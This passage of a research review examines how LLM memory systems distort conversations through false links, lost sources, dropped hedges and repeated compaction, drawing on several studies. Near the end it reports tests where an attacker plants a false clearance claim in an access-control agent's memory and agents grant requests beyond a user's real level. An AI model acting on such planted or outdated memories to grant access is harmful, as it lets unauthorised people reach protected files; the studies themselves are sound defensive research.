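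Comparing question-answering scores would show whether the false links lower accuracy on LoCoMo. The effect might be small, since StructMem's accuracy was only about one point higher with links to older events than without them. The answering model also receives 60 memory entries along with the five summaries, so it can often find the right answer without relying on a link. False links could still be harmful even if the score didn't change, because LoCoMo's questions cover only a small part of each conversation.

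### Possible explanations

Xu and colleagues credit the grounding constraints for this large effect but did not test how two short lines produce it. The explanations in the table are all untested, and more than one could be right.

| Possible explanation | What a test should find |
|---|---|
| To cite a date, the model has to go back to a particular entry, and an invented event has no entry | Fewer invented events, and a much smaller effect if the entries have no timestamps |
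| The line about concrete connections discourages vague links between similar topics | Fewer irrelevant links, even without the line about dates |
| Dates keep events apart on the page, so the model is less likely to merge them | Fewer distorted events and fewer events assigned to the wrong person |
| The model becomes more selective and leaves out doubtful links | Fewer links in total, including some true ones |
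| Dates make links look more reliable to a judge | A higher rate of false links if someone deletes the dates before judging |

The judges' original output should contain labels for the four kinds of false link, which would help to test the first three explanations. Only DeepSeek's counts clearly support the fourth explanation. If the fifth is correct, part of the improvement is not real, and researchers could test this using the existing summaries.

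A claim can also include a real date from the conversation and still be wrong, because StructMem's timestamps show when messages were sent, not when events happened. For example, if Ana said on 3 May that she might leave the bakery, this could become "On 3 May Ana left the bakery" in the summary.

### Evidence from newer models

gpt-4o-mini dates from 2024, and there seems to be no published repeat of the comparison with a newer model. One might expect newer models to need the instructions less. However, the study of 28 models by Zhou and colleagues shows little progress on faithfulness between gpt-4o-mini and GPT-5. Their judge found support for 96.1% of the facts in gpt-4o-mini's summaries, compared with 96.4% for GPT-5. The big improvement was in completeness, where the scores were 49.7 and 81.7. Those summaries each covered one conversation and did not connect it with older events, so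 the study doesn't show how often GPT-5 would write false links.

The closest test on recent models, *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), examined a different error, in which memories no longer show who made a claim. For example, if a third party reports that the user lives in Seattle and the memory reads "The user lives in Seattle", an assistant may treat this as the user's own statement and update the user's profile. Zhan and colleagues call this *authority collapse*.

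They built 350 pairs of histories from customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telecom companies. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim. In one, the user states it directly. In the other, it comes only from a source that can't speak for the user, such as an outside report or a suggestion by the assistant, and the user never adopts it. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then wrote memories from each history with three different instructions:

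1. The minimal instruction asked for lasting and useful information.
2. The second also required the model to keep the passage with the claim.
3. The third added that the model had to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed the claim.

A judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, classified the memories without knowing which model or instruction had produced them. The table gives averages for the seven models.

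| Instruction | Others' claims stored as if they had the user's authority | Others' claims stored in any form | User's own claims stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 21.6% | 25.3% | 58.0% |
| Keep the claim | 55.8% | 83.5% | 98.2% |
| Keep the claim and its source | 9.9% | 82.5% | 98.6% |

The instruction to preserve the source reduced the error from 55.8% to 9.9%. The models kept almost exactly as many claims as before, so the drop did not come from leaving claims out. StructMem's comparison lacks this measurement. The experiment is not a replication, because the instruction was about speakers and uncertainty instead of dates, and the error was a lost source instead of a false link. But it shows that a grounding instruction can still make a large difference to models from 2026.

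It also shows that an error rate can be misleading when a model omits a lot. The minimal instruction had an error rate of 21.6%, compared with 55.8% for the second. But under the minimal instruction, the models stored only a quarter of the other sources' claims, and 85% of the stored claims wrongly appeared to have the user's authority. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 used instructions adapted from Mem0 and made no such errors because it stored none of the 350 claims.

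Zhan and colleagues conclude that instructions help to some extent but that the main weakness is in the underlying models. Their results suggest that the instructions matter at least as much. In the tests with seven sets of instructions adapted from existing memory systems or written for comparison, the share of stored claims with too much authority ranged from 46% for GPT-5.5 to 85% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, less than a twofold difference between models. Among the claims stored under the last two instructions in the table, the share fell from 67% to 12%, which is still a lot if an assistant acts on what it has stored.

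## Do other grounding instructions have the same effect?

Other grounding instructions have had mixed results, and few experiments tested them alone. Zhan and colleagues changed only the instruction and greatly reduced lost sources, much as Xu and colleagues reduced false links in StructMem. Most other researchers also changed the output format, the order of the work or the model's training. They studied doctors' notes, scientific abstracts and meeting transcripts more often than everyday chats.

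### Changing the wording: medical notes

The most careful counts come from medicine. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had a language model write notes from transcripts of 25 primary care consultations. They tried 18 versions of the prompt and workflow, which produced 450 notes. For each note, two doctors from a group of 50 compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

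The transcripts did not support 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47%), and 84 of these errors were major. Twenty of the unsupported sentences concerned causes, so they are the most similar to "Ana adopted a dog to cope". The doctors also checked the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts and found that the notes omitted relevant content from 1,712 of them (3.45%).

Three of the 18 versions are especially informative:

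- **General template.** The prompt lists headings such as history, observations and plan. It warns that every decision is "life or death" and forbids the model to link causes to medical conditions unless the physician did so.
- **SOAP template.** The prompt drops the warning and the rule about causes. It asks for a standard SOAP note, which covers what the patient reports, what the doctor finds, the assessment and the plan. The model has to mark each problem as active, suspected, confirmed, past or unknown, and name the source of any history that didn't come from the patient.
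- **Facts first.** A model breaks the transcript into short facts, and the note is based on those facts.

Both template prompts forbid "any content that isn't specifically mentioned IN THE TRANSCRIPT".

| Errors in 25 notes | General template | SOAP template | Facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 | 188 |

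Asgari and colleagues describe the change from the general to the SOAP template as a 75% reduction in major hallucinations, but the number fell only from four to one. If both prompts were equally prone to such errors, five errors would split at least this unevenly 37.5% of the time. The drop in major omissions is better supported, since the same calculation gives about 2%. The SOAP template produced slightly more hallucinations than the study's first prompt, most of them minor.

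The comparison also can't show whether a ban on additions works, because both prompts contain one. It doesn't test the rule about causes either, and that rule would be the most interesting line to add to StructMem's prompt. The SOAP template did well without that rule, but it differs from the general template in too many other ways. Its status labels could have helped by giving the model a place to record doubt. A model that had to mark Ana's departure from the bakery as confirmed or possible might be less likely to drop the "may".

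The facts-first version was much worse. Minor hallucinations also rose, from 5 with the general template to 29, and the total rose from 9 to 54. The gap is too large to be due to chance. Asking for facts first makes the note depend on a list of facts that may already have lost their context. StructMem also writes its summaries from extracted entries, but its link audit, unlike the doctors' check, can't catch errors made during extraction.

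More than a quarter of the hallucinations in the study came from this one version, so the 1.47% averages good and bad designs. If all 18 versions produced about the same number of sentences, the rate was about 1.2% with the general template and 7.5% with facts first. Asgari and colleagues worked at Tortus AI and were testing their own pipeline, which gave them an interest in low rates. They still published the failure in full.

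Here too, rates per sentence can't be compared directly with rates per note. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if errors were independent, a rate of 1.47% per sentence would mean that 35% of the notes had at least one error. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports hallucinations in 41 of 356 notes (11.5%), which may well be a smaller share of faulty notes, although the reviewers may also have been less strict. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%.

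### Changing the wording: scientific abstracts

A pilot study from December 2025 found no benefit from more complex instructions, but it is weak evidence about grounding. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, Jaaouine and King (2025) had six open models, from Mistral 7B to Qwen2.5 72B, summarise eight abstracts on yeast biotechnology. They used seven prompts, which gave 336 summaries. The baseline prompt was the word "Summarise", followed by the abstract. A longer prompt asked for "a concise abstract summarising this text", and the longest also prescribed five sections, from background to conclusion.

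The researchers expected the longer prompts to bring the summaries closer in meaning to the abstracts. Asking for a concise abstract significantly lowered all three measures of semantic agreement, and the prompt with five sections made no significant difference. Neither prompt told the model to avoid additions, cite anything or keep to what the text states. The result is evidence against the idea that more detailed instructions help in general, but it does not show whether a grounding constraint would help.

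Agreement scores are also a poor substitute for a hallucination rate. The simplest one in the study, ROUGE-1, counts shared words:

ROUGE-1 = words of the source matched in the summary / all words in the source

Take as the source "Ana may leave the bakery. Ana adopted a dog." It has nine words.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | Supported by the source? |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana has a new pet" | 22% | Yes |
| "Ana may leave the bakery because Ana adopted a dog" | 100% | No, the cause is invented |

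The false link doesn't lower the score, because it adds one word and removes none. Measures of semantic agreement, such as BERTScore, compare embeddings instead of exact words, so they would treat "pet" and "dog" as similar. But they still measure overall similarity, which a single "because" changes very little. They can also penalise a summary for being short. The word "concise" may be the only reason the scores fell in this study, since a shorter summary covers less of the abstract.

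Jaaouine and King also found that repeating one or two randomly chosen sentences from the abstract at the end of the prompt raised word overlap. With two sentences, the average over all six measures reached 0.68, compared with 0.55 for the baseline. They consider this a promising way to reduce hallucinations, but it may just have led the models to copy more. Copying does prevent invention, but no person or judge checked the claims, so the scores can't show that the summaries contained fewer false ones. Wang and colleagues had already found that chat summaries with higher ROUGE scores could contain more factual errors.

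### Labels, quotations and bans on invention

Researchers have also asked models to look for errors while they summarise. In *Don't Believe Everything You Read*, Vakharia, Joshi and colleagues (2023) wrote such prompts for GPT-4 and Llama 2, using chats from SAMSum. The ordinary prompt asked for a summary of 10 to 15 words. The hallucination-aware prompt also required a label for every word of the summary, such as "wrong person" or "circumstantial error". In its worked example, Amanda tells Hannah to text Larry, but the summary says Amanda will text him. The prompt labels the mistake and explains how to correct it.

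This is more of a request for proofreading than a grounding constraint, since it doesn't tie a statement to any particular message. Vakharia and colleagues also had GPT-4 label summaries that other models had written. With better examples and more precise definitions of the labels, the F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, rose from 0.36 to 0.71. Better instructions therefore helped a 2023 model find errors in a finished summary, which is a different task from avoiding them while writing.

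By 2026, some prompts for agent memory systems included explicit rules against inventing details. *SAM* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for agents that research questions on the web. When the agent's history gets long, a second model condenses part of it into a summary. That model's prompt includes the instructions "Be factual and do not invent details" and "Distinguish clearly between confirmed findings and tentative inferences".

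The second rule addresses a weakness of StructMem, which writes its guesses about how events relate as ordinary narrative. Under this rule, a summary of Ana's conversation might read, "Confirmed: Ana adopted a dog. Tentative: this may be related to her doubts about the bakery." The summary still includes the guess, but a later reader can recognise it as one.

Hu and colleagues did not test this wording by itself. They varied the training and size of the memory model, the method for looking up old material and the amount of history behind each summary, and measured how many research questions the agent answered correctly. With GLM-4.7 as the agent, the full system averaged 57.0 over four benchmarks, compared with 54.6 for an ordinary running summary. The two systems differ in far more than the prompt, and a correct answer doesn't require a faithful summary, so the result doesn't show that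 either rule caused the gain.

The nearest thing to a "quote first" instruction comes from a study of hospital discharge reports. Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena, Frutos-Reoyo and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, gave GPT-5.2 the records of 20 rehabilitation patients and compared three designs:

1. A single prompt wrote the whole report, with the instruction "Do not invent findings, doses, dates, or treatments".
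2. Ten prompts each extracted the data for one section, wrote it and checked it against the record.
3. Twenty prompts separated extraction from writing. The extraction prompts required a snippet of the original text for each item, and the writing prompts forbade new clinical content.

Two specialists rated the reports from 0 to 3 without knowing which design had produced them. All three designs scored higher than the reports written by doctors and did not differ significantly from one another. Requiring snippets therefore brought no visible gain, but this was a weak test. The ratings combined accuracy with structure, coherence, completeness and readability, so a fluent report with one invented dose could still score well. Agreement between the specialists was only fair (weighted kappa of 0.35). A separate check for hallucinated phrases covered only ten reports, including some by doctors,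 which is too few to rank the designs.

Even with a larger sample, the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the snippets, because the third design also had more prompts and a separate writing step. No published experiment from 2026 seems to have tested the effect of adding only a line such as "cite the message" or "quote first" to a prompt for summarising conversations.

### Choosing from real timestamps

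A model told to cite a time can give one that looks valid but is wrong. Yılbırt, Litvak and Färber (2026), in *Topic-to-Timestamp Alignment by Constrained Evidence Selection*, call this *temporal hallucination*. They studied it using transcripts of 200 municipal meetings and 420 questions about when a topic came up. One person determined the correct times. In the usual approach, software retrieves excerpts that seem relevant, and a model reads them and writes a time in hours, minutes and seconds. Nothing prevents the model from writing a time that appears in none of the excerpts.

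Their remedy is to give each excerpt an identifier, such as C03, and allow the model to answer only with an identifier. Software then looks up the excerpt's start time. The model still has to decide which passage fits the topic, but it no longer writes the start time itself, which it could get wrong.

One experiment changed only the form of the answer. Mistral 7B received excerpts from the same retrieval method in both conditions.

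| Form of the answer | Within 30 seconds of the correct time | Average error | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes a time | 27.6% | 17.5 minutes | 387 of 420 |
| Model chooses an excerpt | 30.0% | 12.7 minutes | 419 of 420 |

Having the model choose an excerpt almost eliminated unusable answers and reduced the average error, but it added only about ten answers close to the correct time. The main obstacle was retrieval, because for half of the questions, none of the five top-ranked excerpts contained the correct moment. A model that must pick one of these excerpts will return a real time from the wrong part of the meeting. Neither prompt allowed the model to answer that none of the excerpts fit.

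Yılbırt and colleagues also compared their complete system, which has better retrieval and longer excerpts, with a standard one. With GPT-5.4, the share of answers within 30 seconds of the correct time rose from 29.3% to 34.3%. With Mistral, the largest errors shrank, but the median error grew from 150 to 204 seconds. Longer excerpts may be part of the reason, since the system returns the start of an excerpt even if the topic comes up a minute later. The standard system also gave fewer usable answers, and if the missing ones were for hard questions, its median error is misleadingly low. In the standard system, the stronger model, GPT-5.4, was within 30 seconds about as often as Mistral, and its average error was larger.

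The same method could work for a memory system. The summarising model would put the identifier of a memory entry after each statement instead of writing a date such as "On 20 June", and software would fill in the date. The model could then no longer invent dates, and a checker would know which entry to read. But the model could still cite a real entry that doesn't support its statement, and the software would then add that entry's date to a false statement.

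### Training models to cite

Models can also be trained to cite sources instead of being instructed to in a prompt. In *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, Pandya (2026) trained six small models of 250 million to 7 billion parameters to answer questions from numbered passages and cite the passage for each claim. The passages came from sources such as Wikipedia and customer FAQs. Training began with translation between English and Hindi, then moved to English dialogues with citations, and later to dialogues in both languages. The hallucination rate was the share of responses in which an automatic entailment check found an unsupported claim.

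After the English dialogues, the rate in English was 0.0% for every model that still produced text. One of these models, LLaMA-3.2-1B, reached zero without citing anything. Its rate had risen from 16.0% before any training to 81.0% after the translation practice, so the fall to zero partly reversed that increase. Its score for correct citations also fell to zero and stayed there in English, although the model later learned to cite in Hindi.

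Pandya's explanation is that the model learned to avoid specific claims. This would lower the rate, which is measured per response, because a response with fewer claims has fewer chances to contain an error. However, a vague summary such as "Ana talked about her life" is faithful to Ana's messages but almost useless.

The one English answer that Pandya prints doesn't fit this explanation very well. Asked about a restaurant, the model replied that customers cannot bring their own liquor to Pizza Hut in Cherry Hinton, which is specific and agrees with the reference answer. It then added several pointless questions about reservations. One answer can't refute the explanation, and Pandya doesn't count claims per response, so vagueness remains a plausible guess. Asgari and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by counting omissions as well as hallucinations. Notes written with their SOAP template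 had fewer major errors of both kinds, so the improvement did not come from leaving things out.

The hallucination rates of zero are also doubtful. Pandya reports a second automatic measure, FactScore, which also uses entailment to judge whether responses agree with the facts. For Gemma-2-2B in English, the hallucination rate fell from 2.3% to 0.0% after training on the English dialogues, but FactScore also fell, from 0.21 to 0.10, which suggests the responses became less accurate. Pandya calls for human evaluation, without which we can't tell which measure is closer to the truth.

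Pandya also tested whether the citations depended on the passages by removing the cited passage in a set of examples and checking whether the citation disappeared, as it should if the model had used that passage. Before training, 77% of Mistral 7B's citations disappeared. After training on the bilingual dialogues, none did, and the model kept citing the missing passages. Gemma also scored zero, but because it had stopped producing citations on these examples. For the two smaller Flan-T5 models, the share rose from about 65% to about 90%.

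Mistral's result is a reason to be wary of source anchors in general. A model can learn to put a message number after every sentence because its training examples look like that, and the number is then no evidence of where the sentence came from. Someone still has to check the sentence against the message.

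## What happens when later summaries and decisions build on a false memory?

A false memory can make an agent fail tasks it could otherwise complete, or grant access it should refuse. Experiments from 2026 show both effects in constructed tests. There is less evidence that errors compound with every rewrite. Repeated summarising clearly loses information, but few of the experiments count the unsupported claims it adds.

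### Rewriting the same lessons many times

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* examines agents that consolidate records of their work instead of conversations. After a task, a language model turns the record of what the agent did into general lessons, which it revises as more records come in. The tasks include simulated household chores (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids.

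The clearest test used 19 ARC-AGI problems that GPT-5.4 solved without any memory. The researchers gave the model the correct solutions and had it write lessons from them. It still solved every problem after writing the lessons from all 19 solutions at once, but it solved only 10 (52.6%) after going through the set ten times and updating the lessons after each problem. The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate and the main text gives it as the success rate, so the safest reading is that the model solved about half.

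The researchers also repeated the whole procedure ten times with 33 problems that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory at least some of the time.

| Lessons available | Average success | Solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one pass through the problems | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The model's 33 out of 33 without memory was guaranteed, because the researchers chose problems it had solved. It might have missed a few in a second set of ten runs without memory, so the average success rates are a fairer comparison. The average hardly changed after one pass, but the model no longer solved a third of the problems at all, so it must have succeeded about 83% of the time on the other 22. The lessons apparently made it more reliable on most problems but unable to solve the rest. After ten passes, its success rate on the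 problems it still solved had fallen to about 64%.

One cause was that the model grouped experiences that didn't belong together. The researchers built a stream of puzzles from six known types and recorded which ones the model combined. When it had to write lessons after every eight examples, it often merged examples of different types. When it could choose to keep raw examples instead, it eventually sorted them correctly, but needed 568 examples before its collection covered all six types. A model that must generalise after eight examples has to do it before it can tell which ones are alike.

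Lessons also lost the conditions under which they applied, as the memory of Mochi's naps did. In ALFWorld, some chores involve moving an object and others involve cleaning it first, and lessons from one kind misled the agent on the other. In WebShop, the researchers found that one lesson made the agent keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now", and that deleting the lesson raised the success rate.

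To find out which part of the process did the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its lessons.

| Permitted updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

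The second and fourth rows differ only in whether the model could see its earlier lessons, and hiding those lessons raised accuracy by 20 points. This is the study's most direct evidence that faults in earlier memories carry over into later ones. Rewriting also hurt accuracy, which rose by about 21 points when the model could delete old lessons but not edit them. Even lessons written without seeing earlier ones did worse than the raw records, so some information was already lost when the model first wrote a lesson.

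In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of tasks without memory, 90% with all the raw records, and between 58% and 85% with lessons from existing methods. But in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone and computer apps, the differences were smaller, and a method that writes lessons did best for two of the four models.

Stronger models had the same problem. Four of them managed their own memories in a coding tool, where they could freely inspect, revise and delete them. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the puzzles without memory, 80% at its best and 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%. According to the paper, every model fell to its starting level or below, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above it.

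All these figures measure whether the agent succeeded. A lesson can fail because it is false, too general or missing a detail, and success rates don't distinguish between these faults. Lessons about how to do a task also differ from summaries of what two people told each other, so the results may not apply to conversations.

### Twenty project constraints

Zahn and Chana (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary compaction in *Facts as First-Class Objects*. They wrote an 88-turn conversation about a software project containing 20 decisions, each stated once. The decisions went against common practice, such as using Python 3.11 instead of 3.12, retrying failed requests seven times instead of three, and avoiding the popular database Redis because the client had vetoed it. A model then summarised the conversation, more work followed, and the model summarised the result again.

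| Compactions | Total compression | Kept | Partly kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 times | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Two | 17 times | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| Three | 31 times | 46% | 1% | 53% |

These are averages over five runs. Each compaction also shortened the text, so the test can't fully separate the effects of repetition and compression. But compression alone doesn't explain the pattern very well. The first compaction cut the text to a ninth of its length and lost no decision completely. The second roughly halved what was left and removed more than a third of the decisions. Perhaps the first compaction removed mostly small talk and working details, leaving little except decisions for the second to remove.

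A lost decision can have the same effect as a false one. If the summary omits the decision to use seven retries, a coding agent will probably use three, as most software does, and nothing in its input will reveal the error. Zahn and Chana write that the model then continues with full confidence. Their results table shows how many decisions survived, but not how often the model's later work violated the missing ones.

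The table also has no category for altered or invented decisions, so it can't establish that omissions were more common than inventions. In a separate test that does address this, Zahn and Chana had Claude compress 2,000 invented facts about drugs to about 3,000 characters, then asked it about 20 of them. Claude answered 40% correctly, said it lacked the information for 60%, and gave no wrong answers.

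The 40% figure is hard to believe. At 3,000 characters, the summary had 1.5 characters per fact, compared with about 55 in the original. Even in a very compact notation, it could hold perhaps one fact in eight. In the paper's comparison of four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered none of the questions after much milder compression, of five to twenty times. The absence of wrong answers is more plausible, but with only 20 questions, the true rate of wrong answers could be as high as 14%.

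### Do the losses compound?

Suppose each compaction keeps any given fact with the same probability s. After k compactions, the expected share of facts lost is

lost = 1 − sᵏ

With s = 0.8, the total loss is 20% after one compaction, 36% after two and 49% after three. Each compaction removes less than the one before because fewer facts are left. The total would grow faster and faster only if each summary kept a smaller share of the remaining facts than the last. In Zahn and Chana's test, the three compactions kept 91%, 68% and 74% of the decisions that had survived until then, so the share kept did not fall steadily.

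Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, predicted the faster pattern, in which error under repeated irreversible summarising grows "super-linearly", meaning more than in proportion to the number of compactions. They tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model, which read a long document in pieces and regularly replaced its working memory with a summary. Twelve facts were spread through the document, and at the end the researchers asked the model for all of them.

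The model recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, with the lowest score at the highest number of compactions. A second version, which kept all the pieces in an archive and looked up the relevant one for each question, recalled about 95%. Most of the summarising version's loss was already present at the fewest compactions tested, and Colaco and Lahjouji themselves report that it lost roughly half the facts at every frequency. This does not fit well with their conclusion that the loss compounds, because if errors had grown super-linearly, a few compactions should have done much less harm than many.

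The comparison with the archive is also less even than the paper suggests. It describes the two versions as having the same average budget, but the archive stores the whole document and the summary does not. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and current agents use models that are probably hundreds of times larger, so its summaries are a poor guide to theirs. And since the score was the share of facts recalled, a summary would not have lost points for invented facts.

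### When a wrong conclusion outlives its evidence

An error is easier to repair while the original information is still available. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested what happens when a memory keeps a wrong conclusion but drops the facts behind it. In one example, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. The researcher plants the false statement that the pens cost $27 in total, and the model concludes that the bill is $55. The model later receives a correction that identifies the cost of the pens as the mistake but doesn't give the right figure.

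A model can now work out the correct total of $46 if its note contains the prices, but even a very capable model cannot if the note contains only the $55 total. Kwon calls the share of cases in which a correction leads to the right answer the *reclaim rate*. Adding irrelevant text to the note without prices didn't help, so the problem was the missing prices, not the note's length.

Given the useless note, four of the eight models confidently repeated the old answer. The others, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, replied that they couldn't tell. But when Kwon made them fill in a required field with no option to decline, as some software does, they entered the wrong value in 72% to 100% of cases. They never entered it when the memory was empty.

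The same thing happened on τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that handle customers' requests. After a correction, models took the correct action in at most 14% of cases when their memory held only the wrong conclusion, and in 60% to 100% when it held the underlying facts. When agents could hand a case to a person, the strongest models nearly always did so and took a harmful action in at most 7% of cases, while open models and gpt-4o-mini took a harmful action in 78% to 96%. Without that option, three of the four strongest models took the harmful action too.

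Kwon's subtitle, "A Lossy Memory Is Worse Than an Empty One", is too broad, since every memory in these tests contained a planted error. A summary that leaves out the steps of a calculation but keeps the correct total is more useful than no summary. The result does apply to false links, because a reader who has only "Ana adopted a dog to cope" can't tell which part Ana said.

Telling the model to keep the facts and drop any conclusion that can be recalculated brought the reclaim rate to 49–88% when a weak model wrote the notes and to 100% when a leading model did. This works for bills because the facts are short and easy to identify. The equivalent for a friendship or a change of career is less clear.

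### Tracing wrong answers back to memory

If an assistant gives an answer that the conversation doesn't support, the fault could lie in the stored memory, in the search that retrieved it or in the model that wrote the answer. *MemGuard* attributes 97.7% of such answers to errors made when the memory was written. The method almost guarantees a high figure, so this result isn't a strong reason to concentrate on how systems write memories.

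The researchers collected 300 wrong answers that existing memory systems had given to LoCoMo questions. Some of the questions had no answer in the conversation, and the system should have said so. For these, GPT-5.2 acted as judge and went through the following steps:

1. If the answer could have come from any entry in the memory store, the error belongs to writing.
2. If not, but it could have come from the entries that the system retrieved for the question, the error belongs to retrieval.
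3. If neither applies, the answering model invented it.

The first step is very broad because the judge has to say yes even if the entry is only loosely related to the answer. The retrieved entries also come from the store, so almost anything that passes the second test has already passed the first. Hardly any errors can reach the second step.

Suppose someone asks why Ana adopted a dog, and the assistant answers that she needed comfort after leaving the bakery. If the store contains "Ana adopted a dog to cope", the error happened at the writing stage. But if the store contains only "Ana may leave the bakery" and "Ana adopted a dog", both of which are faithful, then the answering model invented the motive. The judge could still trace the answer to these entries and attribute the error to the writing stage. The 97.7% figure mainly shows that systems rarely give answers unconnected to anything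 they have stored.

For questions that did have an answer in the conversation, the judge worked in the opposite order. It looked for the correct answer first in the retrieved entries, then in the whole store, and finally in the conversation. This order is more informative because it finds the last point at which the right answer was still available. Retrieval accounted for 63.8% of errors on these questions.

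Human reviewers agreed with 93% of the judge's detailed labels, which is good for distinctions as fine as that between an invented memory and an unjustified inference. This agreement doesn't resolve the problem with the steps, because a person who applies the same broad rule will also assign most errors to writing.

### Separate stores for facts, events and rules

*MemGuard* suggests that many of these errors arise because systems mix different kinds of memory. Its example has three entries about ibuprofen. The first is a general fact, that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma. The second is an event, that a friend of the user took it for a headache and felt better. The third is a rule for the assistant, to recommend common painkillers for headaches. An assistant that retrieves the event and the rule but misses the fact could give dangerous advice to a user with asthma.

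Their system therefore keeps facts, events and rules in three stores. A model splits the conversation into small entries, assigns each to one store, and checks once for anything it missed. It compares a new entry only with others in the same store, so an event can't overwrite a fact. A separate network records how entries in different stores relate. For each question, the system estimates which kinds of memory it needs and divides its search accordingly.

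On HaluMem, this system reached an accuracy of 89.5% for stored memories, compared with 61.9% for Mem0-Graph, the best of the other systems. However, the researchers ran their system on GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-4.1 as judge, and they took the other results from the HaluMem paper, which used GPT-4o for both. When they tried GPT-4o on a random fifth of the data, their system's accuracy was 74.5%, which reduced its lead from 27.6 percentage points to 12.6.

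The system's memories were more accurate, but it did not give fewer false answers than the best rival, MemOS. On HaluMem, it hallucinated in 16.3% of its answers, compared with 15.2% for MemOS, and answered 59.5% correctly, compared with 67.2%. The smaller answering model may explain some of this, but a memory system can store more accurate memories without giving users better answers.

Separating the stores by itself also lowered accuracy on PerLTQA, another set of questions about personal histories, from 76.3% to 69.7%. Accuracy rose to 79.4% only after the researchers added the targeted search and the network of relations. Writing ten entries took about 18 seconds on average, compared with a fifth of a second for MemOS.

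Three stores probably would not prevent the false links in the earlier examples. Ana's new dog and her doubts about the bakery are both events, as are Caroline's and Melanie's visits to Pride fest. Each pair would go into the same store, where a model could still merge the two.

### Acting on an outdated memory

Kwon's other paper, *Manufactured Confidence*, is about decisions made by an agent that controls access to files. The agent has to grant, deny or escalate each request. The four clearance levels, from lowest to highest, are viewer, editor, admin and owner. In most of the tests, a memory wrongly lists an employee called Alice as an admin, when she is a viewer.

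In some of the tests an attacker plants the claim, but the more ordinary case involves no attacker. Kwon wrote four long conversations in which someone mentions early on that Alice has been promoted to admin, and the talk then moves to other subjects. In one version, a later message says that Alice's promotion has been reversed. Mem0 and LangMem both picked up the correction, and the agent granted none of 16 requests above her real level. In the other version, Alice loses her clearance but nobody mentions it. Both products stored the promotion as a current fact, and the agent granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

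An agent could realistically make this mistake, but it is not clearly a summarising error. Alice had been promoted, the speaker said so, and no later message contradicted it. The memory recorded the conversation accurately but had since become false. A system that kept the original message would have had the same outdated information. To avoid the mistake, the agent would need to account for the fact that clearances change and that this memory might be old.

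Including a date in a stored memory does not always prevent wrong decisions. Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", along with a note that she now handles deployments. Kwon writes that the stored fact has no trace of its age, but this memory has a date and is still among the examples that led to wrong decisions. LangMem stored the promotion as having happened "last week", which becomes meaningless once the week is over.

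### Did the products remove the doubt?

By Kwon's count, Mem0 and LangMem turned hedged remarks into flat facts every time, and a store that kept messages word for word never did. This result is weakened by the five test remarks, which were casual but hardly hedged. One of them is "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday", and a memory that states this as a fact has not removed any doubt.

Second, the score only checked for wording that showed where the claim came from. A memory counted as a flat fact if it mentioned the clearance without a word such as "said", "noted" or "user:". The word-for-word store puts "user:" before each message, so it was bound to score zero. The test does show that both products left out who made the claim, which matters for the same reason as in Zhan and colleagues' experiment on lost sources.

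A smaller test with a third product, Zep, is better evidence about hedges. Kwon gave it remarks about twelve invented people. Zep stored the claim as fact, without the doubt, for eleven of them when the remark began with "rumor has it", but for none when it said the person was "probably" an admin. So products can turn rumours into facts, but it depends on how the speaker expresses the doubt.

Losing the hedge can affect decisions. When Kwon put the claim directly into the prompt, without any memory product, five models granted 81% of all requests after reading that Alice's clearance was admin. When the prompt said she was "probably" an admin, the two Claude models granted none and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. When it said "reportedly", four of the five still granted 81%.

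Kwon also tried an extraction prompt that told the model to keep any hedge, attribution or sign of doubt, and "never upgrade a tentative claim into a settled fact". With this instruction, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and escalations rose from 35% to 70% of requests. Statements the speaker had made confidently were still usable, and the agent made no errors on those. This grounding constraint is the same type as the one Zhan and colleagues tested, and it also made a large difference. The test covered few cases, and some hedges still disappeared.

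### "Unverified" labels and a second source

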